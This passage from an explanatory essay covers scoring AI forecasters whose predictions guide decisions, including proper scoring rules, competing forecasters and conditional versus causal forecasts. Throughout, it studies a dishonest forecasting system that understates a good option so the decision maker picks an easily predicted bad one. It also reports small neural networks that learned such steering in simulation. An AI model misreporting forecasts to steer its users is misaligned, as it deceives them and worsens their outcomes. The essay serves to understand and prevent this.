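The method sacrifices a lot when one option is much worse than the other. If the agency tries the worse repair 5% of the time, it loses an average of 2.5 working gates per 100. Trying it 1% of the time reduces the loss to half a gate, but the agency must then multiply the scores from those rare trials by 100, so luck affects the results much more. In a market, the most the user might have to pay traders rises without limit as the chance of trying an option approaches zero.

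Hudson adds that people often can't commit to an option that is bad enough, and may not know exactly how likely they were to choose each option. The agency could try repair B on a minor gate, but it could not leave the barriers down at random during a flood warning, for the same reason it could not randomly withhold the warning.

### Scoring something the decision can't change

The agency can avoid random choices by scoring forecasts of something it will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using forecasts of such proxies to choose an action. For the barriers, a good proxy is the river's height just upstream of the town, assuming the barriers don't affect it. Engineers can use this height to work out how likely the town is to flood with and without barriers.

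A proxy of this kind also makes it possible to score some recommendations without observing what would have happened if they had not been followed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score equal to the value of the recommended action, given a state of the world that the action did not affect. Suppose the system recommends raising the barriers. If the river peaks well below the mark, the barriers were unnecessary, and the agency can subtract their cost from the system's score. If the river peaks far above the mark, the agency can add the value of the damage the barriers prevented.

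This works because engineers already understand what the barriers do. It doesn't help with the floodgates or the intensive care unit, where the user is asking what effect the action itself would have.

### Paying for good results

Another solution is to tie the forecaster's score to the user's success. The agency could give the system one point for every gate that works after repair, whatever the system forecast. An honest system would then earn 0.55 points per gate on average, and one that steered the agency toward B would earn 0.05.

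This score rewards the right choice but not accurate probabilities. Forecasts of 99% for A and 6% for B earn the same 0.55 points, because the agency still chooses A. Boeken and colleagues show how to fix this if the user knows that the options differ by at least some minimum amount. The user adds a proper score for the chosen action's forecast and makes it too small to compensate for a worse choice. Suppose the agency knows that the repairs' success rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. It could use

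points = success + 0.1 × (1 − Brier penalty).

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Choice | Expected points per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | A | 0.625 |
| 99% | 6% | A | 0.606 |
| 1% | 5% | B | 0.145 |

The system now does best by choosing A and stating A's true chance. It can still give any figure below 55% for B.

Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper considers asking an expert only for a recommendation. It proves that, for many kinds of preferences, the right payments can lead the expert to name the option the user would prefer, without the user ever having to choose at random. However, the user doesn't get the probabilities, which may be needed for planning or for checking the advice.

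Both methods require the user to specify what counts as success, which is easy for a floodgate but hard for a national policy. Hudson also warns that the methods can fail if the outcome changes what people value or their ability to report it. For example, if the agency counts repairs as successful when nobody complains, it rewards the system for choosing the repair that produces the fewest complaints.

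### Removing the advantage of easy cases

The dishonest system scores well because B's results are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues' divergence scores, like the one for the two hospital patients, remove this advantage by estimating only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. They also work for conditional forecasts. Suppose the agency gives n similar gates the same repair, each with the same forecast f, and a fraction r of the repairs work. Its score is

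(f − r)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1).

The second term corrects for the part of r that is due to chance. Lower scores are better, and a correct forecast scores zero on average no matter how unpredictable the repair is. Honest forecasts of 55% for A and 5% for B therefore earn the same average score, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the agency toward B.

But the system doesn't lose anything by steering the agency's decision either. If it falsely forecasts that A works 1% of the time, the agency chooses B, and the system's accurate forecast for B still earns an average score of zero. The score removes the reward for a false forecast about A but doesn't reward an accurate one. A skill score measured against the best constant guess has the same weakness, since it gives both systems in the floodgate example 0%.

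The agency can penalize lying by occasionally trying A. It doesn't need to know the probability that it would try A, as it would if it divided scores by probabilities. But it needs at least two cases of every action it takes, so it can't use this method for decisions that happen only once.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to give two forecasters the same question and subtract each one's score from the other's. The resulting scores always sum to zero. If the agency chooses an easier case, both forecasters' initial scores improve equally, so the difference doesn't change.

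The agency also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favorable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. The table shows the first forecaster's expected lead, which is the second forecaster's Brier penalty minus the first's.

| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Choice | First forecaster's expected lead |
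|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 5% | 55%, 5% | A | 0 |
| 1%, 5% | 55%, 5% | A | −0.29 |
| 1%, 5% | 1%, 5% | B | 0 |
| 55%, 5% | 1%, 5% | A | 0.29 |
| 55%, 90% | 55%, 5% | B | −0.72 |

A forecaster that lies about A alone loses, because its rival's honest forecast leads the agency to try A. If both lie, neither gains, but either could take a lead of 0.29 by telling the truth. A forecaster that overstates B also loses, because the agency then tries B. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its answer, the agency chooses the best option and both forecasts for it are honest. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this type produce that result. Hudson infers that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

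The forecasters still have little reason to be accurate about the options the agency rejects. Hudson suggests that the agency always try an option the forecasters disagree about, which would make honest forecasting the best strategy for every option. But if their forecasts differ even slightly by accident, the agency may end up with an arbitrary choice. It would be safer to choose at random among only the options the agency is willing to take. With competing forecasters, this rewards honesty about those options, and the agency never has to risk a disastrous one.

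The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, it may again gain by steering. Suppose A works 55% of the time and B works 50% of the time, but the second forecaster believes B works only 10% of the time. If the first forecaster claims 56% for B, the agency tries B. The first forecaster is then off by 6 points and the second by 40, which gives the first an expected lead of 0.16. The agency ends up with the slightly worse repair because one forecaster could gain from the other's ignorance. Hudson leaves this case to future work and considers it less of a concern when both forecasters are copies of one model. However, copies share their mistakes, and two forecasters that are wrong in the same way both score zero.

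A starting forecast supplied by the user can also bring the problem back. According to a comment on *Conditional prediction with zero sum training solves self*, an earlier forum post about the idea, the starting forecast may be worse for some actions than for others. The forecasters would then prefer the actions where they could improve on it most, just as the trader wanted the manager to hire developer A. But forecasters have no reason to make the world less predictable to hurt their rivals. According to a reply in the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, unpredictability hurts every forecaster equally, so it cancels out.

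Hudson tested the method in the same simulation where small neural networks had earlier learned to steer a decision maker among eight actions. This time, Hudson trained new networks to compete from the start. In one version, each network competed against an exact copy of itself. In another, the same network produced two slightly different forecasts because parts of it were randomly switched off. In both versions, the networks became more accurate about all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Hudson then applied the methods to networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than training that only stopped rewarding it. These results support the theory, but the networks were tiny, and Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex settings, especially with real data.

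### Conditional questions and causal ones

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. Alexander gives the example of someone who asks in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might continue into 2027.

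Suppose these are the chances:

| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose. Yet the last column shows that the election result has no effect on the economy. The conditional forecasts are what to expect after learning who won, but a voter wants to know what difference the result would make, which is a causal question.

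The flood agency's records could mislead it in the same way. Suppose a nearby town has weaker barriers that only halve the chance of a flood. Its crews raise them on dangerous days, when the chance would otherwise be 80%, and leave them down on ordinary days, when it is 10%. The town floods on 40% of the days when the barriers are up and 10% of the days when they are down, so the barriers seem to cause floods. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem in their results on decisions by assuming that nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. An agency may satisfy this assumption if it acts only on the forecast, but not if its staff also act on phone calls from the reservoir.

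FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a larger error of this kind. It asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model's forecast was 62% if US lawmakers paused the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if they didn't. Its reasoning was that lawmakers would pass a pause so quickly only after a great shock, which might itself be a disaster, not that the pause would cause one. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance. The 62% may be a sensible answer to the question, but a lawmaker could easily read it as a reason to vote against a pause. It would also be hard to check, because a condition with a 1.5% chance is met in only about one question in 67.

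Adding more conditions can bring a forecast closer to a causal answer. In the election example, the probability is 70% in cases with a bad economy in 2026 and 20% in cases with a good one, whoever wins. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI systems could do this with many conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but only somewhat more work for an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar and that there are no studies of how well it works. The method corrects only for causes that someone thought to include.

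FutureSearch takes a simpler approach, telling its system to imagine advising a decision maker who will choose soon, and to forecast each alternative as a separate hypothetical in which other people react realistically. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's guide, directs users to this tool when they control the condition themselves. FutureSearch says the method requires a specific decision maker, enough background information, a decision in the near future and a choice that is hard to reverse. Grantmaking often meets all four requirements. The company judges from its system's reasoning that the forecasts are about as good as a human adviser's, but it reports no scored test of the causal answers, and its record on ordinary questions can't substitute for one.

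### How well AI systems answer such questions

The best AI forecasters have done well on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year before November 2026 and found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They believe AI is still worse than top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess how it compares with an average smart person. They expect a new benchmark to give a better measure within a few months.

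Causal questions are harder to test because history happens only once. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A tester can save a game, change one thing and play it again.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused computer-run games at turn 60 and gave forecasters a report on each civilization's cities, money and technology. The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions about events 30 to 210 turns later. Nine models that completed every part of the study averaged Brier scores from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The models made almost no mistakes about the situation at turn 60, so they had understood the reports.

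To test causal questions, Lee and colleagues changed a saved game by making one civilization a republic or giving it 500 more gold, then continued the game and scored the forecasts against what happened. They also checked whether conditional wording alone made Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts worse. When the stated condition changed nothing, the model scored 0.165, compared with 0.169 without the condition. When the civilization really became a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. This suggests the model had trouble predicting the effects of the change rather than understanding the wording. But Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to be a full benchmark, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

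A November paper with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), reduces the role of luck by replaying each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60. The replays show how often each event happens, so the paper can score the 24 models it compares by how much worse they do than a perfect forecaster. Divergence scores have to estimate this gap from a handful of real cases.

Its Freeciv questions concern natural conditionals, where the condition arises in some replays without anyone changing the game. Suppose a civilization becomes a republic in 300 of the 1,000 replays and ends up richest in 120 of those. The correct conditional forecast is 40%. The chance that it would end up richest if testers made it a republic may differ, because civilizations that become republics may have been richer already. To find that chance, testers still have to change the government themselves and replay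 the game.

It is unclear how well skill at Freeciv predicts skill in the real world. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.43) between scores on their game and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, while real governments and voters adapt. Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may still be similar in both settings. That is plausible, but testing it would require real decisions with known effects, such as those studied in randomized trials whose results the models have not seen.

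### Keeping score when the rejected options stay hidden

An agency that always takes its adviser's best-rated option will finish the year with scores for those options alone. It should say so when it reports them, because a good average over 100 chosen repairs doesn't show whether the 100 forecasts for the rejected repairs were accurate. It should also record how well its decisions turned out. The dishonest system has an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 even though only five gates in 100 work. A neighboring agency using repair A has fixed more than half of its gates.

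When two options have nearly equal forecasts, the agency can choose between them by tossing a coin. If the forecasts are right and differ by two percentage points, the agency loses about one success per 100 decisions by doing this. But an option that the system gives a 1% chance of success will be left out of the coin tosses, so the agency also needs a way to question very low forecasts. It could ask a second system which rejected option seems most underrated, then try that option where failure would do little harm.

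A few trials can expose a large lie. If A works 55% of the time, there is a 91% chance that at least one of three trial repairs will succeed. If the forecast of 1% were right, the chance would be 3%. Smaller errors take far more trials to detect. The agency would need about 200 to reliably tell a true rate of 55% from a forecast of 45%. It can run that many on floodgates over several years, but it can't run repeated trials of building and not building the flood wall.
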